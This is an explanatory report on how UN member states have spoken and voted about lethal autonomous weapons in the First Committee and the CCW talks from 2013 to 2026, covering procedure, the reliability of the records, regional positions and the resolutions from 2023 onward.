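# What states have said about autonomous weapons in the UN First Committee since 2013

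## The First Committee, the Geneva talks and the records they leave

The First Committee handles disarmament and international security for the United Nations General Assembly. All 193 member states sit on it, each with one vote, and it meets every October in New York. Since 2013 delegations have stated their views there on autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Since 2014 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular arms, have also discussed these weapons in Geneva. Anyone who wants to know where a state stands has to follow both forums, because they work under different rules and leave different kinds of records.

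### Four terms

If a soldier launches a drone towards a stretch of road and its software picks out and strikes a vehicle that matches a stored profile, the drone is an autonomous weapon, because no person chose that vehicle. A drone whose pilot watches a screen and decides when to fire is not an autonomous weapon, even if software does most of the flying. UN texts mostly use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. In 2013 Egypt, France and Pakistan spoke of lethal autonomous "robots" or "robotics" instead, and campaigners prefer "killer robots", so a search of the records for any single phrase will miss some speeches.

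*Human control* is the human judgement and intervention that states say must remain over the use of force. An operator who confirms each target before a drone strikes would supply it. States disagree on whether a commander supplies enough of it by fixing the area and hours in which the drone may look for targets. A government that calls for human control therefore commits itself to little until it says what that control consists of. *Campaigning at the UN in New York*, a 2013 bulletin from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, reports that Richard Moyes of the group Article 36 urged diplomats to work out how much control is enough. A year later the Netherlands told the First Committee that states still needed to discuss what they meant by "meaningful human control".

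A *legally binding instrument* is a treaty, or a protocol added to the CCW, that imposes legal obligations on the states that join it. The CCW protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently is an example. States can also settle for a political document that is not legally binding. Adedeji Ebo and Katherine Prizeman of the UN's disarmament office recount in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (2026) that states did this on small arms in 2001, at a conference originally expected to negotiate a binding text.

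The *two-tier approach* would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The CCW already treats landmines this way. It bans anti-personnel mines that detectors cannot find, and it allows mines that do not destroy or deactivate themselves only inside fenced, marked and monitored areas. For autonomous weapons, the approach might ban systems that no human can control and limit when and where the others may be used and what they may target. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres also asked for a binding instrument with both "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (quoted in Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

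### October in New York

A First Committee session has three stages. It opens with a general debate, in which each delegation surveys disarmament as a whole and may devote a paragraph, a sentence or nothing to autonomous weapons. Thematic debates follow, divided into seven clusters according to UN News' *THE COMMITTEES* (2018). Most of the detailed remarks on autonomous weapons come in the cluster on conventional weapons. In the last stage, "action on drafts", the committee decides on the resolutions that delegations have submitted. The 2013 session ran from 7 October to 5 November, a typical length.

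Voting is routine in this committee and has become more common. In 2018 it approved 26 of 68 drafts without a vote. In 2025, by Ebo and Prizeman's count, 49 of 63 drafts went to a vote, and delegations voted another 160 times on separate paragraphs. A paragraph vote lets a state reject one paragraph and still support the text as a whole. Delegations may also give an explanation of vote, a short speech before or after the decision that sets out their reasons or records a reservation. Even when a draft passes without a vote, a state can use such a speech to object to much of its content.

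The First Committee only makes recommendations. Under rule 65 of the UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure*, the Assembly normally takes no final decision on an item until it has the committee's report. The plenary, which has the same 193 members, takes up the reports in December and votes again. It seldom reopens the debate, since rule 66 provides for a discussion only if a third of those present and voting want one. The 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons passed the committee by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, and the plenary by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*, part of an archive that a peace organisation maintains. Higher attendance probably accounts for most of the change in the totals, since 169 states took part in the committee vote and 177 in the plenary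 vote.

Assembly resolutions are recommendations and do not legally bind member states, but they record majority opinion, supply wording that later texts reuse, and set up talks. In 2018, for example, the committee approved two working groups on rules for states in cyberspace. The Assembly can also open treaty negotiations by resolution, as it did for the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but it cannot make any state join the resulting treaty. No nuclear-weapon state took part in the 2017 negotiations.

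Reaching Critical Will's *UN General Assembly First Committee* criticises the committee as a "resolution-generating machine" that votes on near-identical texts year after year, while delegates read out positions fixed in their capitals. If delegates do repeat what their governments have approved, a change in the wording of their speeches is likely to be evidence of a change in policy.

### Geneva and the rule of consensus

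The CCW had 128 parties in March 2025, so about a third of UN members were outside it. Those states can speak and vote on autonomous weapons in New York, but they have no say in CCW decisions.

In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, published a report that called for a moratorium on "lethal autonomous robots" and for a high-level panel to propose an international framework. The Human Rights Council debated the report in Geneva that May. In November the CCW's parties agreed to hold informal expert talks, which took place from 13 to 16 May 2014 under a French chair and again in 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 the parties replaced these talks with a formal Group of Governmental Experts, open to every party, which has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. The CCW's review conference decided in November 2026 what should follow.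 Russian opposition had weakened the text of that decision, according to AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

One state could have that effect because the CCW decides by consensus. Consensus, unlike unanimity, requires only that no state formally objects, so a state may join it while disliking much of the text. But one objection is enough to stop a decision, even on procedure. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia accepted the rules of procedure on the understanding that non-governmental organisations would keep to their specialities and not accuse any state party of anything. The Russian delegate added that the decision would be void if they did otherwise. The chair took note, asked for objections, heard none and declared the rules confirmed. The exchange is in UN Transcripts' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

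The case for staying in Geneva is that consensus keeps militarily important states in the talks. Ebo and Prizeman observe that the expert group's discussions have included states sceptical of any new rules, and a treaty without the countries that build autonomous weapons would leave those countries free to continue. Mexico made the opposing case most bluntly, telling the First Committee in 2024 that consensus had turned into a veto power.

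States have bypassed consensus forums before, with mixed results. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Earlier, frustration with the CCW had helped push governments to negotiate bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the UN. A majority can therefore get a treaty text through the General Assembly, but that does not ensure that the states that matter most will sign it.

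The two procedures also produce different evidence. Under consensus, several states may share an objection and let one delegation voice it; Ebo and Prizeman describe states that "hide behind" the one that blocks. An observer can therefore infer very little from silence in Geneva. A recorded vote in New York shows whether each participating state voted in favour, voted against or abstained.

### What the records are worth

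The verbatim record is the best source for quoting a First Committee speech or checking a quotation from one. The First Committee is the only Main Committee of the Assembly entitled to verbatim records, according to the UN General Assembly's *Disarmament and International Security (First Committee)*. The UN issues them in six languages, with symbols such as A/C.1/77/PV.26, which stands for the First Committee's 26th meeting in the Assembly's 77th session.

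UN press summaries appear on the day of a meeting or soon after. They are useful for finding out when a subject came up, but unreliable for finer detail. One headline of 29 October 2013, preserved in UNODA's *First Committee Press Releases, Draft Resolutions, Statements, Secretary-General's Reports, and Side Events*, describes "Delegates Troubled by Trend towards Autonomy" in robotic weapons but does not name them. The summaries' wording also misleads newcomers. They report that the Assembly "would" do something under a draft "approved today" because the plenary has yet to vote on it.

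Many delegations submit the text of their speech, and these texts are often the easiest records to find. They show what a delegation planned to say, which is usually but not always what it said. The online collections are incomplete, so a missing text does not prove that a state did not speak. The chair of the September 2026 meeting in Geneva reminded delegations that the website would carry only the statements they submitted. For the general debate of 2013, Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from First Committee 2013* lists Ireland, Israel and Mexico, but the UN's page has none of the three. One of the two lists names Jamaica as the speaker for the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) on conventional weapons, and the other names Trinidad and Tobago.

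Machine transcripts are the newest kind of record. Software turns the audio of a public meeting into text, and a second model tries to identify who is speaking. UN Transcripts' *What is this?* warns users that the results are not official and that nobody should cite them as authoritative. The warning is justified, since the transcript of the September 2026 meeting gives the Swiss chair's name as Thoni, Thorne, Tony and Toni, once calls the Preparatory Committee the "Proprietary Committee", and writes LAWS as "laws". When a delegate speaks another language, the English text also depends on the interpreter's wording. These transcripts are good for locating a passage and for following a meeting that has no other public record yet. That is the case for the Russian intervention above, where the general meaning is clear but the exact wording is not reliable.

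The official reports of the Geneva talks have a different weakness, which is that the parties adopt them by consensus and so leave out anything a party was prepared to block. For example, the *Final report* (2025) of the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties opens by repeating what earlier meetings decided about the expert group's mandate, but does not show there which states wanted a stronger one.

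Voting sheets are the firmest evidence, within their limits. The UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) runs to 85 pages and gives, for each draft, the sponsors, the totals and the name of every state that voted for, voted against or abstained, including in votes on individual paragraphs. It also records "voting intentions", the corrections that delegations submit after pressing the wrong button or missing the vote. The Arms Trade Treaty vote is reported as both 154 and 156 in favour because Angola, which had abstained, and Cape Verde, which had not voted, later told the secretariat that they had meant to vote yes. The sheets don't list absentees, so readers have to work them out by subtraction. In the committee's 2025 vote on autonomous weapons, 24 of the 193 members cast no vote. The sheets also don't give states' reasons, which are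 in the explanations of vote.

### Who keeps count

Few people read all this at source. Most rely on two civil society organisations, and both want a particular outcome.

Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, has reported on the First Committee and archived its documents since 2002. It files statements by debate, day and speaker. It puts explanations of vote on a separate page, next to the draft they concern, so someone who reads only the statements page will miss the reservations in them. The organisation openly combines analysis with advocacy, and this shows in its commentary. Its committee totals for the first four drafts of 2025 match the UN's voting sheet, including all 20 paragraph votes.

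Stop Killer Robots, the coalition behind the 2013 bulletin, began its work in April of that year and campaigns for a treaty. It searches First Committee statements for references to the weapons and counts every state that raises the subject. Its *Back to the United Nations in New York* reported that "at least 20 nations" had expressed views by 23 October 2014, almost all of them in favour of further talks in Geneva. It also printed the passages, which are more informative than the count. Only Cuba, Ecuador and Pakistan asked for a ban. The United States, also among the twenty, thought it too early to say where the discussions should lead.

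The same method can undercount, because the twenty include only states that spoke for themselves. The Non-Aligned Movement and the African Group also spoke in 2014, each for dozens of governments. The 2013 bulletin's figure of "at least four states" dates from 23 October, days before that year's debate on conventional weapons, so it is not the total for the session. The bulletin names 19 states that attended briefings on the subject, among them the United Kingdom and the United States, but attending a briefing does not commit a government to anything. The records also contain small errors, such as the date of Austria's speech, which the coalition gives as 15 October and Reaching Critical Will's list gives as the 14th.

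Since the committee began voting on the subject, the coalition has been able to cite a larger number of states. It headlined its news item on the October 2026 vote *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The headline is correct, but it would be inaccurate to repeat it as 163 states in favour of a treaty, because a delegation can vote for a resolution and then explain which parts of it the government does not accept.

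## What delegations and groups have said in the debates

### From exploratory talks to calls for a treaty, 2013 to 2021

Most governments that raised autonomous weapons in the First Committee in October 2013 asked for little beyond talks. Stop Killer Robots' *More states speak out at UN* (2013) counts 16 countries that had raised the issue by the end of the month. Nine of them had never publicly stated a view before: Costa Rica, Ecuador, Greece, India, Ireland, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Africa.

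France, Greece, Japan, the Netherlands, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted the talks held in the CCW, mainly because military and legal experts already met there. The United States also favored the CCW because the treaty's parties include states "that have incorporated or are considering incorporating" autonomous capabilities in their weapons. It supported an "informal, exploratory discussion".

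Three delegations already wanted limits on autonomous weapons. Costa Rica asked states to consider national moratoria and to discuss "eventual prohibition". Egypt wanted regulations in place before anyone developed or deployed the weapons. Pakistan wanted them "brought under international regulation" together with armed drones, and warned states with such weapons that they too would become vulnerable once the technology spread. Austria, Costa Rica and Ecuador also raised autonomous weapons in connection with drones, which were already killing civilians, while fully autonomous weapons were still a prospect.

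The UN's summary of the 29 October debate, *First Committee Speakers Greet Arms Trade Treaty as 'Epoch-Making' Achievement* (2013), omits the Dutch passage on autonomous weapons and keeps only one remark from the Swiss passage on them, that the challenges "needed to be understood and clarified". In the text that the campaign printed, Switzerland also asked for a "structured intergovernmental dialogue" in the CCW.

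None of the campaign's extracts from 2013 contain the phrase "human control". The closest wording was France's "the place of Man in the decision to use lethal force". In 2014 the Netherlands discussed "meaningful human control", and Cuba, Ecuador and Pakistan asked the committee for a ban. By October 2017, a month before the expert group first met, the campaign counted 19 states in favour of a ban. About half had taken that position during 2016, mostly in Geneva. Twelve of the 19 were Latin American and none belonged to NATO. Two, the Holy See and the State of Palestine, are UN observers and have no vote in the First Committee.

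During the expert-group years, the main demand shifted from a ban to a legally binding instrument. In August 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed in Geneva that the group negotiate such an instrument to secure meaningful human control. More governments could support this than a ban, because they did not have to decide in advance which weapons the instrument would prohibit and which it would only regulate. The CCW's parties did not take up the proposal. In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles, which require humans to remain responsible for decisions to use weapons but do not include the phrase "meaningful human control". The group made no comparable progress in 2021 or 2022.

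### Austria's statement for 70 states

On 21 October 2022 Austria read out the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) on behalf of 70 states, including itself, in the First Committee's debate on conventional weapons. UNA-UK's *UK joins states at the General Assembly calling for action* described it as the largest cross-regional statement on the subject up to then.

The 70 states that signed the joint statement saw an "urgent need" for "appropriate rules and measures", such as "principles, good practices, limitations and constraints". Either a treaty or a voluntary code could contain all of these. The states also stressed that people must exert "appropriate control, judgement and involvement" when they use weapons. Listing judgement and involvement alongside control accommodated governments that disagree about control. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons,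 for instance, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not mention meaningful human control. The signatories acknowledged in the text that states "may have different understandings" of these terms.

The statement also describes a two-tier approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law (the law that governs conduct in war) and regulate all others. The 70 states listed this approach among the points on which the Geneva talks had produced "convergence", but did not ask for it outright. The prohibition would require very little change from a reluctant government, because using a weapon that cannot comply with the law is already illegal. The regulation would be the new obligation, and the statement does not specify its content.

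Article 36's *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons* (2022) says Austria obtained so many signatures because the drafters avoided disputes over whether the outcome had to be a legal instrument and whether the CCW was the only place to produce it. Article 36, which campaigns for a treaty, thought the political dynamics mattered more than the wording, since NATO members that had held back from a treaty had now signed alongside states that demanded one. It urged governments to choose in 2023 between a free-standing negotiation and one with a UN mandate, but they chose neither that year.

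The list of signatories supports the claim of breadth, but it has some large gaps. France, the United Kingdom and the United States signed, as did 14 Latin American states and every EU member except Poland. Only four African states signed (the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Lesotho, Namibia and Sierra Leone). China, India, Israel, Russia and Turkey did not sign, nor did Cuba and Pakistan, two of the three countries that had asked the committee for a ban in 2014. States don't have to explain why they didn't sign, so an absence could mean that a government found the text too strong, found it too weak or never replied.

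### The same delegations twelve years apart

At least eight of the countries that spoke about autonomous weapons in 2013 did so again on 23 October 2025, and comparing their statements shows which of them changed position. The 2025 wording comes from a machine transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 14th plenary meeting* (2025).

| State | October 2013 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | National moratoria, and discussion of "eventual prohibition" | Binding instruments that prohibit fully autonomous weapons |
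| Egypt | Regulations before development or deployment | A two-tier approach, and a new process under UN auspices |
| South Africa | "Further discussions" | Elements that will serve as a basis for negotiating a binding instrument |
| Switzerland | A "structured intergovernmental dialogue" in the CCW | Negotiations once the expert group has finished, preferably in the CCW |
| New Zealand | Continued work with civil society on new weapons | "Effective multilateral rules and limits" |
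| Netherlands | An "informal discussion" in the CCW | "Clear and technology agnostic measures" where existing law falls short |
| United Kingdom | Discussion in the CCW | Praise for the expert group's progress |
| United States | An "informal, exploratory discussion" in the CCW | "Shared understandings" in the expert group on responsible development and use |

South Africa and Switzerland moved furthest, from wanting to understand the subject to wanting negotiations. The three NATO members at the bottom of the table accept talks that are far more structured than those they accepted in 2013, but none of them asked for a treaty. New Zealand's position is harder to determine from this speech alone, because "rules and limits" could be binding or voluntary.

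Egypt added detail to its position at each stage. In November 2023 its delegate said that an algorithm "must not be in full control" of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). By 2025 Egypt wanted the expert group's work to lead into an "inclusive" UN process. It signed the CCW in 1981 but never ratified it, so it has no say in the treaty's decisions and has a practical reason to want the next stage to take place outside the treaty.

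A government's praise for the expert group indicates almost nothing about its position. In 2025 South Africa praised the group's progress and wanted a treaty, while the United States also praised it and called the group the "best forum". Russia welcomed its "meaningful work" the next day (UN Transcripts). A delegation's position is clearer from what it wants to happen after the group reports. Stop Killer Robots (2025) noted that 42 states had jointly called in Geneva that September for negotiations based on the chair's "rolling text", the draft that the group revises from session to session. Stop Killer Robots (2024) had counted far more, "more than 120 states", as calling for negotiations on a binding instrument, but that count covers all regions and forums, including states outside the CCW.

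The 2026 debate on conventional weapons ended on 22 October. According to a summary of that day, reposted beside UN News' *UN chief, Red Cross renew call for rules on lethal autonomous weapons*, delegates called for "binding global governance of autonomous weapons". The summary does not name the delegates, but it describes a demand for binding rules, whereas the UN's October 2013 headline mentioned only a worry.

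### What the groups ask for

Group statements make support look larger and more uniform than it is. In October 2025, for example, Indonesia spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement, which has about 120 members. On behalf of the whole Movement, Indonesia said only that autonomous weapons raise ethical, legal and security questions that states should examine thoroughly. It attributed the call for "new legally binding provisions" to the members that are parties to the CCW.

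The machine transcript of the 2025 speech obscures this distinction because it has "Non state parties to the CCW", which would mean countries outside the CCW. The speaker almost certainly said "NAM States Parties", a phrase the Non-Aligned Movement (2022) used in Geneva when it spoke for "NAM States Parties and other States Parties to the CCW". The 2025 speech therefore does not support attributing a demand for a treaty to all 120 members of the Movement.

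Even the narrower group is divided. India, which belongs to both the Movement and the CCW, voted against the committee's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. The Movement's CCW parties were already calling for binding rules in 2018, when they asked in Geneva for an instrument with prohibitions and regulations, and for moratoria until one existed. Indonesia did not ask for a moratorium in its 2025 speech, but speaking time was limited and it promised to upload a fuller text.

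The European Union's members agree on the CCW as the forum and on the general principle of human control. Six countries that were then members (Austria, France, Greece, Ireland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom) spoke individually in 2013, and France and Greece supported the CCW most strongly. By 2018 the EU was jointly arguing in Geneva that humans must make decisions on lethal force and be accountable for them. In October 2025 it told the First Committee that the CCW was "the relevant international forum" and that it expected "concrete results", but it did not say whether those results should be binding.

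That omission hides a difference among EU members. Austria leads the resolutions on autonomous weapons in New York and wants a treaty. The Netherlands, which chaired the expert group, recognised the "military necessity of autonomous capabilities" in its national speech and pointed out that the group's mandate does not prejudge the nature of the instrument. Germany asked only that the group fulfil its mandate. Czechia had endorsed a set of draft articles that the United States was promoting. An EU speech is therefore good evidence of what the most cautious members will accept, but not of what Austria or Ireland wants.

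Latin American governments have the longest record of asking for new law. Costa Rica, Cuba and Ecuador had all spoken on the weapons by 2014. At a conference hosted by Costa Rica in February 2023, participants from across Latin America and the Caribbean issued the Belén Communiqué, in which they agreed to work together for the urgent negotiation of a binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations. Mexico made the same demand in the First Committee in 2025, saying that the chair's text already offered a solid basis and calling for "a legally binding instrument".

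The Caribbean Community's position took shape quickly. None of its members appears among the 30 governments that the campaign listed in 2013 as having spoken publicly on the weapons, and of its members only the Bahamas joined Austria's statement in 2022. In September 2023, at a conference in Trinidad and Tobago, the community adopted a declaration in favour of a binding instrument that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Small states with no arms industry would give up little under a treaty, which may help to explain the speed, but they also have little leverage over the countries that build the weapons.

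African positions vary more. Five African governments were on the campaign's 2013 list (Algeria, Egypt, Morocco, Sierra Leone and South Africa). In April 2024 Sierra Leone hosted members of the Economic Community of West African States, who called for a binding instrument in the Freetown Communiqué. The African Group, which speaks for the whole continent, was much vaguer in the First Committee in October 2025. It aligned itself with the Non-Aligned Movement, devoted nearly all of its statement to small arms, and closed with a sentence on the "legal, ethical and humanitarian" implications of emerging technology. That emphasis is understandable, because illicit rifles kill far more people in Africa than autonomous weapons do. The Arab Group, which spoke next, did not mention autonomous weapons.

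### China's conditional support

China is the only permanent member of the Security Council that says it supports a binding instrument, but its conditions could postpone one indefinitely. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) backs negotiations "when the conditions are mature". States would first have to agree on the characteristics of the weapons and the scope of regulation. China also considers the CCW the most appropriate forum, and any party there could use the consensus rule to block that agreement.

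China's own definition would leave a treaty with very little to cover. In a paper for the expert group in 2018 it listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

- it carries a lethal payload;
- no human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets;
- it learns from its surroundings and can develop abilities beyond what people expected.

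A weapon must meet all five tests to fall within the definition. A drone that hunts for tanks without further instructions fails the third test if its operator can recall it. A system that selects its targets carefully also falls outside the definition, because it is not indiscriminate. Few armed forces would want a weapon that meets all five tests, since their own troops could not switch it off, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks.

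That same year China told the expert group that it favoured a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not on their development or production. In 2022 it proposed dividing the weapons into "unacceptable" systems, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which may be highly autonomous so long as they remain under human control. This resembles the two-tier approach that Austria and Egypt support, but almost no weapons would be prohibited if the 2018 characteristics define "unacceptable". China's speeches are evidence that it does not object to a treaty in principle, but only weak evidence that it would accept one restricting weapons it might build.

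In its 2025 speech, China also called on countries to show restraint in developing AI weapons and to keep military AI "safe, reliable and controllable". These non-binding appeals cover a far wider range of systems than a treaty based on China's definition would.

### The Red Cross and the 2026 deadline

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, speaks in the First Committee as an observer. In May 2021 it recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It said states should restrict all other autonomous weapons by limiting the types of target, the duration, area and scale of an attack, and the situations in which forces may use them, chiefly to places without civilians. A human should also have to supervise the weapon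 and be able to intervene in time.

The second prohibition separates the ICRC from most governments. Suppose an army installs a gun that fires on anyone who enters a fenced strip of land, and a guard can switch it off. The ICRC would prohibit the gun because its targets are people. China's 2018 definition would not cover it, because a guard can switch it off. Under the two-tier formula in Austria's joint statement, the gun would be prohibited only if the army could never use it lawfully. Governments would argue case by case about whether a lawful use exists, such as in a zone that only enemy soldiers enter. A speaker could hold any of these three positions and still call for prohibitions and human control.

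In October 2023 the *Joint call* by Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked governments to conclude a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" by 2026. Guterres and Spoljaric accepted that existing law applies to autonomous weapons. They argued for new rules because states "can hold different views about how these general rules apply", so that without a specific agreement each government would judge its own weapons. This answers the objection that the existing law of war is sufficient, provided the new rules are more precise than the old ones. A treaty that merely repeated the duty to comply with humanitarian law would not resolve the disagreement over how that law applies.

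The UN and the ICRC renewed their appeal on 25 August 2026, four months before the deadline, as The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning machines that target humans autonomously. Laurent Gisel, head of the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, told reporters that armed forces already use autonomous weapons on the battlefield and in "broader environments", which raises the danger to civilians. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that experts knew of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous weapon had directly targeted people. The ICRC was therefore asking governments to ban a practice before its use had been confirmed, as the CCW's parties did with blinding lasers in 1995.

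In a June paper, the ICRC (2026) set out a sequence for the autumn in which the First Committee would pass a resolution reaffirming that negotiations were urgent, and the CCW's review conference would open talks on a new protocol in November. Gisel delivered the ICRC's *Statement to the UN General Assembly's First Committee* (2026) on 14 October, a month before the conference began. On 20 November the ICRC (2026) said it regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

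## How states have voted and the reasons they gave

### From collecting views to "future negotiation"

A year after Austria read out the statement for 70 states, Austria and a cross-regional group of governments submitted the First Committee's first draft resolution on autonomous weapons. The committee approved the draft on 1 November 2023, and the plenary adopted it on 22 December as resolution 78/241. The Assembly stressed an "urgent need" to address the concerns these weapons raise, asked the Secretary-General to report on governments' views, and put the subject on its agenda for 2024. The campaign Stop Killer Robots welcomed the text in *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), but thought it did not go far enough because it did not call for negotiations.

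In resolution 79/62 of December 2024, the Assembly ordered two days of informal consultations in New York, open to every member state. It also noted the Secretary-General's calls to "urgently conclude negotiations" on a binding instrument, but states can note a call without agreeing with it or committing to act on it. According to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), a small number of "highly-militarised states", which the campaign did not name, had demanded changes that narrowed the draft.

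Resolution 80/57 of December 2025 strengthened the wording on negotiation by bringing it into the operative part of the text, where the Assembly makes its requests. The Assembly called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation", as Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports. But an "instrument" need not be a treaty. The CCW's parties had told the expert group to formulate elements of one "without prejudging its nature", a phrase quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Action Treaty* (2024), so a government that wants only a voluntary code could still vote for the resolution. In a concession, the sponsors ordered no further consultations in New York and only encouraged states to hold "further exchanges". This left the work in Geneva, where any party can block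 it.

When Austria introduced the 2025 draft, it told the committee that a legal framework "with clear red lines" remained an Austrian priority. Austria did not request one in the draft, presumably because it wanted the votes of governments that would have rejected that request.

The list of sponsors changed more than the votes did. Fifteen NATO members, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, co-sponsored the 2023 draft. Only Belgium, Croatia and Norway did so in 2024, and only Belgium in 2025, when Cuba and Venezuela became sponsors. Sponsoring a draft shows more commitment than voting for it, so the change suggests that NATO governments grew warier as the text moved towards negotiations. It doesn't prove this, since a government can stop sponsoring a draft and still vote for it.

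The list of "additional sponsors" in the UN library's catalogue entry for resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), most likely belongs to a different resolution, so it is not reliable evidence of who sponsored this one. It includes China and Russia, along with Guatemala, Mexico, the Philippines and Venezuela. The last four cannot have joined later because they were already listed as sponsors on the draft of 14 October. The entry also cites the record of the 51st plenary meeting for these names, although the vote took place at the 52nd.

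### What the totals show

The table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Resolution | Committee vote | Members casting no vote in committee | Plenary vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164–5–8 | 16 | 152 in favour |
| 79/62 (2024) | 161–3–13 | 16 | 166–3–15 |
| 80/57 (2025) | 156–5–8 | 24 | 164–6–7 |

The committee's yes vote fell by five between 2024 and 2025, but this is poor evidence of lost support because eight fewer members took part in the 2025 vote. Abstentions also fell, from 13 to 8, and the share of participating states in favour rose from 91 to 92 per cent.

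Attendance also changes the totals between the committee and the plenary. Podar (2024), in *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, attributes the gain of five votes in 2024 to Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. The first four had already voted yes in committee in 2023, so they were not new supporters. In 2023 the yes vote fell from 164 in committee to 152 in plenary. The plenary voted seven weeks after the committee, three days before Christmas, and absences are a more likely explanation than a dozen governments changing their minds in that time.

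In October 2026 the committee voted on autonomous weapons for the fourth year running. Stop Killer Robots counted 163 states in favour, seven more than in 2025 and one fewer than in 2023. Support has been roughly level since the first vote and has little room to grow. The total is less informative than which states do not vote in favour and what the supporters do not accept.

### The passages that divided states in 2023

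The United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), a verbatim record, shows how states voted on the first resolution on autonomous weapons and the reasons they gave. The committee first voted separately on individual paragraphs of the preamble (the opening passages that give background and reasons) and the operative part. On the resolution as a whole, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates abstained.

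| Passage | For–against–abstaining | States against |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble, 4th paragraph: effects on stability, risk of an arms race | 149–1–13 | India |
| Preamble, 6th paragraph: human rights | 148–5–8 | Belarus, India, Mali, North Korea, Russia |
| Preamble, 7th paragraph: earlier conferences on the subject | 147–4–11 | Belarus, Mali, North Korea, Russia |
| Paragraph 1: "urgent need" to address concerns | 154–0–12 | None |
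| Paragraph 2: report on states' views | 150–0–16 | None |
| Paragraph 3: views of outside organisations | 152–3–9 | Belarus, Mali, Russia |
| Paragraph 4: place on the next agenda | 154–3–9 | Belarus, Mali, Russia |

No state voted against the "urgent need" paragraph. Russia abstained on it and voted against only the human rights and conference paragraphs and the last two operative paragraphs, which involved outside organisations and kept the subject under discussion in New York. Its delegate said the wording showed a clear intention to move the issue from the CCW to the United Nations. Russia therefore opposed the Assembly's involvement as much as anything the Assembly might say about the weapons.

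Iran's reasons for abstaining help explain the votes on the preamble. Its delegate thought human rights should be discussed in other UN bodies, and objected to praise for a conference that "intentionally excludes certain member states". Cuba, which has wanted a ban since 2014, also abstained on the paragraph about the conference.

The request for a report drew the most abstentions in the table. Four African states, Congo, Lesotho, Namibia and South Africa, abstained on it but voted for the resolution as a whole. South Africa explained that the CCW's parties had already made their views known and that the report would be costly. The United Arab Emirates voted for all four operative paragraphs but abstained on the resolution as a whole.

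### The objections and the replies

Opponents of a treaty mainly argue that the CCW is the right forum, that existing law is enough, that there is no agreed definition, and that rules would be premature. The arguments about the forum and about prematurity go back to the debates of 2013 and 2014. Many delegations combined several of the four arguments in their 2023 explanations of vote.

**The CCW is the right forum.** Russia called the expert group "the only and best forum" and pointed out that all the key states working on the technology take part in it. China, India, Israel and Turkey also preferred the CCW and warned against a parallel process. Australia, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United States did the same but voted yes. Pakistan also preferred the CCW, and wanted the expert group to develop a new CCW protocol with prohibitions and regulations. A government's preference for the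 CCW therefore does not show whether it wants binding rules or how it will vote.

Supporters reply that the CCW leaves too many countries out. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini Symposium*, the Austrian ambassador Kmentt (2026) told Asian and Pacific governments that membership is especially incomplete in their region, while the weapons have consequences "for all of us". Indonesia gave a similar reason for its yes vote in 2023. Brazil, which had chaired the expert group for two years, thought the group could benefit from fresher views from a wider audience. Human Rights Watch complains that a handful of major military powers have exploited the consensus rule to block every proposal to negotiate a treaty. These replies make a good case for letting all states speak, but they do not answer Russia's point about the key states, which could still stay out of a treaty negotiated in New York.

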